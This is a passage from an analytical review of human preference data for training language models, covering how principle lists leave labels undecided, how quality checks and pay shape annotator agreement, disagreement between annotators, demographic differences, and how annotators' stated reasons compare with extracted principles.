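Even a detailed guideline will not cover every pair. Buyl and colleagues measured how often a list of principles leaves the choice to the annotator. They call this discretion, a term from legal theory, where judges also have to weigh general principles.

Take three principles: be helpful, avoid harm, and refer people to experts. A user asks what to do about a bad headache.

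- **Consensus:** one answer recommends a painkiller and a doctor if the pain lasts, and the other tells the user to stop complaining. At least one principle favours the first answer and none favours the second.
- **Conflict:** one answer is "take an aspirin" and the other is "see a doctor". The first gives more direct help, while the second refers the user to an expert.
- **Indifference:** the answers are "see a doctor" and "go and see a doctor". No principle favours either.

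Buyl and colleagues used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that involved the public in choosing a model's principles. The principles range from "be helpful" to "support democracy". For each principle, GPT-4o decided which answer in each pair followed it better, or that neither clearly did. The researchers then compared these verdicts with the human labels.

| | HH-RLHF (harmlessness part) | PKU-SafeRLHF |
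|---|---|---|
| Pairs with consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Pairs with conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Pairs with indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Consensus pairs where the human label went the other way | 28.9% | 14.4% |

The principles therefore settled only about half the pairs in HH-RLHF and fewer in PKU-SafeRLHF. These shares depend on the list of principles. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles would reduce indifference but probably also create more conflict.

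The figures also help to explain why constitutions reproduce so few labels. Imagine a predictor that follows the consensus where one exists and tosses a coin on every other pair. On HH-RLHF it would match

$$0.507 \times 71.1\% + 0.493 \times 50\% \approx 61\%$$

of the labels. That is about what Henneking and Beger's constitutions achieved on harmlessness labels from the same dataset. The agreement may be a coincidence, because their principles were different and a language-model judge should beat a coin on some of the remaining pairs. Still, a perfectly sensible list could score this low simply because it often has nothing to say about the pair.

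When principles conflict, the human labels show which one prevailed. For two principles *c* and *c*′, Buyl and colleagues define the supremacy of *c* as the share of their conflicts in which the label agrees with *c*. They calculate an overall ranking from these shares, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked lowest.

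The task partly explains this apparent ranking of the annotators' values. Helpfulness was bound to rank low because these are the reversed red-teaming labels. The order of the other principles is more interesting, but it is based on fewer than 400 pairs with any conflict, spread over as many as 210 pairings of principles. In some pairings, the principles conflicted only once or twice.

Razeghi adds that the judgment needed in such cases may not be the annotator's. It can come from the instructions, a tie-breaking rule or the way a developer combines labels, and the finished dataset does not record which. For example, an annotator who applied OpenAI's rule about high-stakes tasks would appear to be using her own judgment when she was carrying out OpenAI's decision.

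### A consensus according to GPT-4o

Buyl and colleagues call a label arbitrary if it goes against a consensus among their 21 principles. That word is too strong for the evidence, because the annotators had never seen the principles and GPT-4o judged which response each one favored. The researchers acknowledge that applying even a single principle, such as "reject cruelty", can take judgment, and that GPT-4o's own biases may affect the result.

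Several language models also judged which answer was better overall. GPT-4o's choices contradicted the consensus on 0.65% of the HH-RLHF pairs, which mostly shows that its own judgments are consistent. The rate was 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3, so the judgments of other capable models did not fully match GPT-4o's. The rate for human labels is higher still, at 28.9%, but it is not directly comparable. The models could decline to choose, and pairs on which they did were excluded, whereas every pair in HH-RLHF has a human choice.

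Reward models can help test whether annotators' departures from the consensus were slips. A reward model learns what many labels have in common, so it should not reproduce most random errors. The HH-RLHF labels went against the consensus on 28.9% of pairs, while a reward model that Buyl and colleagues trained on them did so on 21.8%. In PKU-SafeRLHF the figure barely fell, from 14.4% to 13.6%. Many departures therefore seem to follow a learnable pattern, which could be a value missing from the list, an effect of the instructions, a shortcut or a habitual misreading by GPT-4o. Some of the reward model's departures must be its own mistakes, since it correctly predicted only about 75% of the HH-RLHF labels.

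Anthropic's researchers wrote the crowdworkers' instructions, yet Bai and colleagues found that the two groups agreed on only about 63% of some 320 pairs. The GPT-4o consensus agreed with the crowdworkers' labels on 71% of the pairs where it existed, though those were probably the easier pairs, and the two samples differ. Anthropic trained a useful assistant on these labels despite the 37% disagreement with its researchers, so 29% disagreement with a list does not by itself show that the annotators were arbitrary.

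Buyl and colleagues conclude that current practice resembles a "kangaroo court" in which annotators hold unchecked power. Their data support a more modest claim, that general principles leave many labels undecided and developers rarely record what decided them. For instance, one version of PKU-SafeRLHF has a single overall label that combines helpfulness and safety. The researchers infer that this label put helpfulness first, because its ranking of principles differed from the helpfulness labels' ranking on 25.6% of comparisons and from the safety labels' ranking on 32.1%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the difference is only weak evidence for that inference.

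### How checking produces agreement

Many annotation projects test annotators against reference answers, often called golden labels. Bai and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers label a small set of items themselves, mix them in with the ordinary work and compare the annotators' answers with their own. Annotators are then "incentivized to modify their behavior to better match the golden labels", and beginners have an incentive to match experienced colleagues. Annotators who cannot tell which items are tests have reason to treat every item as a test.

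Suppose an annotator's own opinion matches the reference answer on 70% of pairs, but with practice she can predict the reference answer 90% of the time. To keep her job, she must match the reference answer on at least 15 of 20 hidden test pairs. She has a 42% chance of passing if she gives her own opinion and a 99% chance if she gives her prediction.

Suppose that all her colleagues are in the same position, and that each departs from the reference answers independently of the others. Two annotators who give their own opinions will agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), while two who predict the reference answer will agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement rises by 24 points even though nobody's opinions have changed. A constitution extracted from the second set of labels would reproduce its labels more accurately, but it would describe the views of the person who wrote the reference answers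 rather than those of the annotators.

This is not a fault if the developer wants annotators to extend its own judgment. Coyne objects when a company uses annotators this way but presents their labels as independent human judgments, because responsibility for the model's behaviour then appears to shift to the annotators. He compares this risk to what Rubel, Castro and Pham call "agency laundering" and suggests calling it "responsibility laundering".

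OpenAI screened its InstructGPT annotators partly for agreement with its researchers, and these annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second, unscreened group from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening cannot have been the main source of agreement. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on four-fifths of the annotators and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new annotators and 72.4% for those in the training set. They reasonably take this as a sign that the models generalise to other people's preferences, but everyone in the test had worked under OpenAI's instructions, and shared instructions could produce the same result as shared preferences.

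Anthropic tried having crowdworkers review each other's conversations and found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. Crowdworkers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the answers were harder to tell apart. If Anthropic had used those scores to decide whom to dismiss or how much to pay, it would have rewarded people for asking easy questions, and the dataset would have lost many of the cases where values matter most.

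Scale AI put every annotation for both HelpSteer datasets through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia also brought in two more annotators when the first three disagreed widely, then kept the three scores closest together. This rule can produce agreement even among people who answer at random. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two options, at least three must choose the same one, so the three closest answers are always unanimous. Three coin-tossers would normally be unanimous only a quarter of the time. The effect in HelpSteer2 was smaller because Nvidia used a five-point scale and most items never reached five annotators.

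*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), citing the *Diverging Preferences* study, attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref to pure error. The rule makes sense if dissenting scores are mistakes, but on that estimate most of the scores it filters out are not.

### Pay and conditions

The way annotators are paid affects how long they spend on a choice. Anthropic's regular workers came in roughly equal numbers from Upwork and Mechanical Turk, which pays per task. In a typical week, the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons, four to six times as many per person as the Upwork workers. Bai and colleagues say the Mechanical Turk workers opted into more tasks and their pay encouraged quicker conversations. Labels from people with a reason to hurry therefore dominate the data, and the shortcuts that hurrying encourages probably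 do too.

Anthropic tried to limit the problem by aiming to pay well above California's minimum wage and by raising the rate when workers reported that a slower model made tasks take longer. No comparison of labels from hourly and per-task workers shows how much the form of payment mattered. A developer that kept the records could easily test this by extracting a separate constitution from each group's labels.

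These papers include little direct testimony from annotators. Nineteen of OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors answered an anonymous survey. Overall, they enjoyed the work, thought the pay was fair and appreciated the contact with researchers, though some found the task repetitive. The survey was voluntary and came from the company paying for the work, so the unhappiest contractors may not have replied.

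The companies that ran the projects documented all of this themselves, but their documentation does not show whether vendors impose tight time limits or refuse to pay for work that departs from a reference answer. Either practice would strengthen annotators' incentive to predict the vendor's verdict. Establishing whether vendors do these things would require internal instructions, court records or annotators' own accounts, and one worker's complaint would remain an allegation until records or other workers supported it.

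### Labels that come from a chatbot

An annotator under pressure could also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. The label would enter the dataset as a human preference. Annotators who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with each other, so a vendor that removes annotators with low agreement, as an ordinary quality check, could end up removing those who still judge for themselves.

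Figures from Buyl and colleagues suggest that if GPT-4o had secretly supplied 30% of the HH-RLHF labels, the share going against the consensus would have fallen from 28.9% to about 20%, making the annotators seem more principled. The ranking of principles would have shifted too. Supporting democracy ranked near the top for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, but twelfth of 21 in the human labels.

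Such a shift could help a developer detect the problem but would not prove it, since a new guideline or a different group of annotators might have the same effect. Recording whether people type, scroll or switch windows before choosing would give more direct evidence, but it would mean closer surveillance. The calculation also does not show how many annotators use chatbots. If many do, the principles a language model extracts from their labels partly describe another language model's preferences.

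## Disagreement between annotators and the make-up of the annotator pool

Developers and vendors often remove labels that go against the majority. The information they lose depends on why the annotators disagreed. Suppose a user writes that he has failed his driving test for the third time. One answer lists the most common reasons for failing, and the other offers sympathy. Two annotators who pick different answers may want different things from an assistant, or they may want the same things but understand "helpful" differently. One of them may also have misread an answer or pressed the wrong button. A developer can discard the dissenting label without losing anything only in this last case.

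### How often annotators disagree

The main study of this question is *Diverging Preferences*, for which Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotators' labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been public only in combined form. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, whose annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, a one-point gap counted as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

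The two percentages are not directly comparable, because MultiPref has four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three annotators will split 48% of the time and four will split 59% of the time. A high rate of disagreement can also arise when annotators want the same thing. If all annotators had the same preference on every pair, but each independently picked the wrong answer 12% of the time, four annotators would still split on about 40% of pairs, close to MultiPref's figure. An error rate of 12% is plausible, given how often people change their choice when they see a pair again.

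Pairs where annotators strongly prefer opposite answers are better evidence of real disagreement, because careless clicks are less likely to explain them, although an annotator who misread an answer could also feel strongly about it. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, at least one annotator significantly preferred the first answer and another significantly preferred the second.

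### What the disputed pairs look like

To find out why annotators had disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes, which they grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their chance-corrected agreement was moderate, at 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A disagreement can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

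| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
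| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators. They also classified only disputed pairs. Answers often differ in length even when annotators agree, so a difference in length in a disputed pair does not show that length caused the dispute.

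*Diverging Preferences* may also provide less evidence about annotator error than *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* assumes when it puts pure error below a quarter of disagreements. The last row of the table covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, which one annotator may notice and another may miss or forgive. An annotator who presses the wrong button leaves no trace in the text, so nobody can tell from reading the pairs how often that happened.

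Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, yet audits of preference data also find that annotators on the whole favour longer answers. Both can be true because a majority can prefer length while a large minority dislikes it. The principle "select the longer answer" in a constitution would then reflect the majority's preference, but a reader could easily assume that annotators agree on it.

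Later work has mostly refined the categories. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates ambiguity, where the instructions do not say enough to settle the label, from impossibility, where the item itself does not contain enough information. It treats subjectivity, where the label depends on the annotator's own values or beliefs, as a further problem and suggests better instructions as a remedy. That suits a developer who wants annotators to extend its own judgment, but it would remove the influence of annotators' values from the labels, which is what someone studying those values needs to observe.

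*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that they interact. It also distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. This distinction suggests testing whether knowing who the annotator is helps to predict her labels on new pairs. If it does, her dissent is not just random error, but it could still come from her values, her reading of the question or a habitual shortcut.

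### How models treat disputed pairs

An ideal reward model would give two answers similar scores when people are divided about them. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models instead predict a clear winner, much as they do when annotators agree. They found the same when they trained the models on every individual label rather than only on the majority choice.

They also tested whether the gap between a model's scores for two answers could reveal a strongly disputed pair. They measured how often a model ranks a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random undisputed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. Another, which predicts how many annotators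 will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both improve on the Bradley-Terry models but still miss much of the disagreement.

Language-model judges have a similar problem, which matters here because they often apply extracted principles. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When people were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A judge using a constitution may therefore pick a clear winner where people disagree, especially if the constitution gives no clear guidance.

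### When annotators read the question differently

Ghafouri and colleagues describe how careful annotators with settled views can still disagree because they understand the same word differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Psychologists who design tests call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

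The user who failed his driving test could get three answers. *A* explains why people fail, *B* comforts him, and *C* tells him how to book a lesson and a new test. The first annotator always picks *A*, the second *B* and the third *C*, even if they see the answers again a week later or in a different order. Each gets a perfect consistency score, although they are answering three different questions. They might all agree if the developer asked which answer was kindest.

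Detecting this requires comparing people with one another and comparing their answers to several related questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest three methods:

- **Differential item functioning** compares people who match on related questions. Suppose annotators from two groups all agree that *A* is more informative and *B* is kinder. If 80% of one group but only 30% of the other call *A* more helpful, the word "helpful" works differently in the two groups.
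- **Factor analysis across groups** looks at which ratings rise and fall together. If ratings of helpfulness follow ratings of kindness in one group and ratings of detail in another, the groups are probably judging different qualities.
- **Cognitive interviews** ask people how they understood the question and reached their answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators.

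If annotators disagree because they value different things, personalised assistants may be appropriate, but if they have understood the question differently, the developer should fix the question. These causes of disagreement can be hard to separate. For example, someone may read "helpful" as "kind" because she believes that kindness is what an upset person needs, in which case her reading expresses a value.

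A constitution extracted from the pooled labels would hide the problem. It might list "select the more informative answer", "select the more supportive answer" and "select the more actionable answer" as three things that annotators want, even though each annotator applied only one of them.

### Who supplies the labels

A few people can have a large influence on a dataset. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and about 20 people supplied 80% of the early HH-RLHF data. Even if those 20 contributed equally, the labels were about as concentrated as if 31 people had split the work evenly. The table compares HH-RLHF with two later datasets. Its figures come from the Community Alignment paper by Zhang and colleagues, except for the higher count of HH-RLHF annotators.

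| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 or 143, depending on the count | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Labels linked to individual annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| People in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 (US and UK) | 2,215 (five countries) |

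A larger annotator pool is not necessarily representative. *PLURAL* (2026), a more recent multi-country dataset, criticises PRISM for skewing heavily towards Western countries. Community Alignment's annotators come from only five countries and work for a data-labelling company.

Annotators in a representative pool also need to choose between answers that express different values. In a separate survey for the Community Alignment paper, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the populations of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They chose between answers that researchers had selected to express contrasting values, such as traditional and secular ones. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when ordinary language models wrote four answers to each of the same prompts, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values.

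### How much groups differ

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate a model's answers on five qualities. The model had no safety training, and all the prompts concerned gender. Participants rated answers instead of choosing between them, so the ratings are not preference labels, but they show how different groups can respond to the same text.

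The researchers report the differences as percentages from an ordinal regression, so they are presumably changes in odds. On that assumption, the last column of the table converts each difference into the share of the first group that would rate an answer above a given point if half of the comparison group did.

| Groups compared | Quality | Reported difference | Share of first group above the point |
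|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 45% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher | 61% |
| People aged 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower | 37% |

These differences are noticeable, but people within each group also disagreed a great deal. Corrected for chance, agreement about toxicity was only 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A constitution meant to represent conservatives would therefore misdescribe the views of many of them.

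Group differences can carry over into trained models. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. In the same study, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using the majority vote.

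In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two anonymous models at once and choose the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth.

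A shift of 2.8 places may reflect only a small difference in preference, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Chance also shifts ranks, but it is unlikely to explain why age matters more than politics or ethnicity, since the researchers collected similar numbers of comparisons for each group. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells access to such samples, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters. However, they have released the data for others to check.

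Expertise seems to affect the strength of annotators' preferences more than their direction. In MultiPref, non-experts preferred long answers more strongly than experts did, and Findeis and colleagues found similar differences for other traits in *Feedback Forensics*. Structured formatting had a strength of 0.22 to 0.23 for experts and 0.25 to 0.26 for non-experts. Both groups disliked conciseness, with a strength of about −0.27 for experts and −0.31 for non-experts. Changing the proportion of experts would make these preferences somewhat weaker or stronger, but no mixture of the two groups would reverse them.

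### Separate constitutions for two groups

In the original paper on Inverse Constitutional AI, Findeis and colleagues used constitutions to compare two groups of participants in PRISM. Participants born in one region had ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, and those born in another had ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. The constitutions for the first group favoured concise answers, while those for the second often asked for more detailed descriptions. Each constitution predicted its own group's choices better than the other group's.

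The way the researchers selected the pairs weakens this apparent evidence that the regions value different things. For the first group, they used 30 pairs in which a participant had preferred Mistral-7b, and for the second, 80 pairs in which a participant had rejected Llama-2-7b. The chosen answer in the first set always came from Mistral-7b, so any typical feature of that model would fit the labels, whoever had chosen it. If Mistral-7b writes short answers, labels from people in any region who preferred it would produce a constitution about conciseness.

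The researchers also tested the constitutions on the same pairs that had produced them, because there were too few pairs to hold any back. A fairer comparison would use all of each group's choices, regardless of which model won, test the constitutions on new pairs, and account for differences in topic, since PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts.

### Differences between individuals

Community Alignment has enough labels per person to study individuals. Movva and colleagues extended their regression so that each annotator could have her own coefficient for a feature:

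$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_a z + \gamma \ell), \qquad \beta_a \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta, \tau^2)$$

As before, *z* measures how much more strongly answer *A* shows the feature than the other answer does, and ℓ is their difference in length. The coefficient β*ₐ* is annotator *a*'s preference. We assume that these preferences follow a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation τ, so a larger τ means that annotators' preferences differ more.

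Annotators disagreed most about writing in paragraphs instead of lists. The mean was −0.37, so they preferred lists on the whole, but τ, the spread between annotators, was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. This figure is the share of the bell curve above zero rather than a count of people, so it assumes that preferences follow such a curve.

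The same calculation gives rough estimates for other features. With a mean of −0.28 and a τ of 0.22, about 10% of annotators would favour answers that emphasise sustainability. About 11% would favour cultural or spiritual reflections over practical details. A constitution with the rule "select the answer with lists" or "select the practical answer" leaves out these minorities, even though both rules correctly describe the majority.

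Some individual differences follow group boundaries. Movva and colleagues found that the preference about lists varied with age, gender and education. Preferences about spiritual reflections varied with politics and education, and those about sustainability varied with politics and country. The paper gives only p-values for these results, which show that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance but don't measure how large they are. In a dataset of this size, even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value.

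Allowing for an annotator's taste in formatting also improved predictions slightly, raising the chance of correctly ranking a winning pair above a losing one by 1.1 percentage points after 16 of her conversations. So at least part of the disagreement about lists is a stable difference between people. It is less clear whether to call that difference a value, since someone can prefer paragraphs simply because she finds them easier to read.

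### Why consistency is a separate question

Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as gender, ethnicity, age, income and politics barely predicted the *inconsistency* scores of 97 PluriHarms annotators. The largest demographic difference was between women and others, at 0.044 on a measure that averages a little under 0.9, and it could easily have been chance. They found a similar pattern in PRISM.

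This result does not conflict with the evidence that groups make different choices. If 100 people from one group always chose lists and 100 from another always chose paragraphs, knowing someone's group would predict every choice they made. It would not help predict how consistent they were, because everyone would be perfectly consistent. Groups could also differ in consistency while making the same choices overall. Two groups could each choose lists half the time, one because its members have firm but opposite tastes and the other because its members answer at random.

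The finding is weak evidence against the explanation that demographic groups' choices differ because some groups are more careless than others. If one group were much more careless, its choices would move towards 50% even if both groups wanted the same things, but it should also look less consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found little sign of that. The evidence is weak because their measure can mistake careful judgment for inconsistency.

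### How the mix of annotators can reverse a principle

Suppose a developer asks annotators to choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one. In group X, 70% prefer the blunt answer, and in group Y, 30% do. Nobody makes mistakes, and everyone understands the question in the same way. If group X supplies a share *s* of the labels, the blunt answer wins

$$p = 0.7s + 0.3(1-s)$$

of the time.

| Source of the labels | Share from group X | Share from group Y | Blunt answer wins | Extracted principle |
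|---|---|---|---|---|
| The annotators hired | 80% | 20% | 62% | "Select the more direct answer" |
| A sample matching the public | 30% | 70% | 42% | "Select the gentler answer" |

The principle reverses when group X's share of the annotators falls below half, even though no one has changed their mind. The original principle reflects a sincere preference of most of the people hired, so it isn't an artifact of the kind that fatigue or a misleading guideline would produce. But it misdescribes the public, and neither collecting more labels from the same mix of annotators nor repeating pairs would reveal this.

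A group's influence on the extracted principles depends on its share of the labels, not its share of the annotators. If the two groups had equal numbers of annotators but members of group X worked four times as fast, group X would still supply 80% of the labels, and the resulting constitution could favor its preferences even though the team was balanced.

Reweighting can correct the result if the developer knows each annotator's group and its share of the public. With 1,000 labels, the 800 from group X would each count as 0.375 of a label and the 200 from group Y as 3.5. The blunt answer's share would then fall to 42%. The reweighted result is less precise because it relies heavily on the 200 labels from group Y. If all the labels are independent, the margin of error rises from about 3 points to 4.5.

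Petrova and colleagues used a method of this kind to match their rankings to census data. It works only for traits the developer has recorded, and only if the people hired from a group make the same choices the rest of the group would. A 60-year-old who takes online surveys may have different tastes in chatbots from one who does not. For HH-RLHF, even the simple correction is impossible, because the released labels are not linked to the annotators who gave them.

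## Comparing extracted principles with annotators' own reasons

Even with a perfectly balanced annotator pool, we don't know why each person chose as they did. The obvious way to find out is to ask them, and several studies have compared annotators' stated reasons with what an algorithm infers from their choices.

### Written explanations in Community Alignment

Some of Community Alignment's annotators wrote short explanations of why they preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues did not train their sparse autoencoder on these explanations, so they could use them to check its features. For 5,000 random pairs, they gave GPT-5 the annotator's explanation and descriptions of the four features most active in that pair. GPT-5 marked 60.4% of the explanations as mentioning at least one of the four features. The rate was 33.3% with four random features that were inactive in the pair.

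One annotator wrote that the list format made a cycling route easier to follow, which matched the feature about itemised lists. Another praised an answer for "the widest range of interesting content", which did not match a feature about arts and creative expression.

The 33.3% baseline is high because many explanations and some features are vague. An explanation that praises "helpful and practical tips" will match the feature about concrete, practical suggestions in almost any pair. If active features produce accidental matches at the same rate, about 41% of explanations match for reasons other than accident (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.333 ≈ 0.60). If the four matches are independent, an explanation matches a single active feature about 21% of the time and a single inactive one about 10%.

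GPT-5 was also instructed to ignore direction, so the test checks whether an annotator's reason and a feature concern the same subject, but not whether they reflect the same preference. An annotator who liked an answer's discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". Someone who chose a restaurant tip because it mentioned sustainable ingredients would match the sustainability feature, although the principle extracted from the whole dataset would penalise sustainability.

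A match is also weak evidence that the feature caused the choice. Active features describe how the answers differ, and an annotator justifying her pick will naturally mention a difference. If she picked the longer answer because it was longer, but wrote that she liked its clear steps, her explanation would still match a feature about steps. The result is better evidence that the features describe differences people notice, and that the language model did not invent them.

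Language models may also find matches too easily. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people judged whether facts about a user were relevant to a prompt. They said yes about 20% of the time, while language-model judges said yes 40% to 60% of the time. If GPT-5 was similarly lenient, both of Movva and colleagues' rates are too high. But leniency does not easily explain the 27-point gap between the two rates, because GPT-5 produced both.

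### How well people know their own reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments. *Aligning to Illusions* recounts their best-known experiment, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The rightmost pair was almost four times as popular as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position. People instead described nonexistent differences between the stockings.

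An annotator swayed by a response's length may say she chose it for its accuracy. A language model extracting principles also tends to propose accuracy in such cases, so the two would agree and both be wrong. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

*Aligning to Illusions* also tested people on preference labels, having 50 participants each judge 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. For four of those pairs, the page where participants explained their choice showed the answer they had rejected and presented it as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps. One participant picked an answer that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by reference to Venus, then justified the other answer as "specific and accurate", quoting a claim that appeared only in that other answer.

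But when participants didn't notice the swap, 62% of their traceable justifications still described the answer they had picked rather than the swapped one. Language-model raters traced 69 justifications to the original choice and 42 to the swapped answer, and found another 71 too vague to trace. Participants evidently remembered something about the answer they had picked, though it may not be what made them pick it.

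There is stronger evidence for self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Earlier studies typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to observers, who described that person's weights less accurately than the person did. This suggests that people were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

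These findings are compatible with the stockings study because Morris and colleagues gave people a list of attributes that were all sensible reasons for choosing a home or a film, whereas hardly anyone would think of position as a reason for choosing stockings. Annotators can probably report the qualities they deliberately weigh, but they may miss the influence of length, position or layout, which are also among the most likely artifacts. If annotators mention a feature, that is moderately good evidence that it mattered to them, but the lack of a mention is poor evidence that it had no effect.

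Some methods also learn from the features people don't mention when they explain a choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a person chooses between two mushrooms and says which features mattered. If she mentions colour and shape, the algorithm treats weight as irrelevant and creates extra training examples that swap the two weights but keep her choice the same. It can then learn from fewer comparisons. If an annotator praised accuracy but was swayed by length, this method would train a reward model to ignore length. That would misdescribe how she chose, but it might well describe her values better than her labels do.

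### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

PRISM's participants stated their priorities before they saw any answers, so these statements cannot be after-the-fact justifications for a particular choice. They rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was that a model had qualities such as being factual, helpful or safe. Helpfulness averaged 90 and factuality 89, but reflecting the participant's own values only 54. After each conversation, participants also rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favourite opening answer. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between these later reasons and the earlier priorities.

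*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared 1,396 participants' stated priorities with their ratings of 29,347 answers. Of the features measured, length was the most strongly associated with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference to the ratings, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 on average.

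Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings. The result depended on how the researchers measured the quality. The last column shows how many more points a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality added to a person's rating for each standard deviation increase in the priority they gave it.

| Measure | Example for factuality | Extra points |
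|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.08 (could be chance) |
| Twelve features of the text combined | The mix that best predicts how factual participants found an answer | 0.42 |
| Other participants' view of the model | How factual they found that model's answers | 0.93 |

People who gave factuality high priority tended to favour models that others had found factual, but they did not tend to favour answers full of numbers and names. The effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, so general quality does not explain it. The effect is small compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the highest and lowest ratings in a conversation.

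A principle about a visible feature can therefore conflict with what people say they want only because the feature measures it poorly. Conversely, "select the longer answer" and "I wanted the factual one" look like different reasons but might describe the same choice, because participants perceived longer answers as more factual. These data cannot show whether the longer answers contained more facts or only seemed more factual because of their length.

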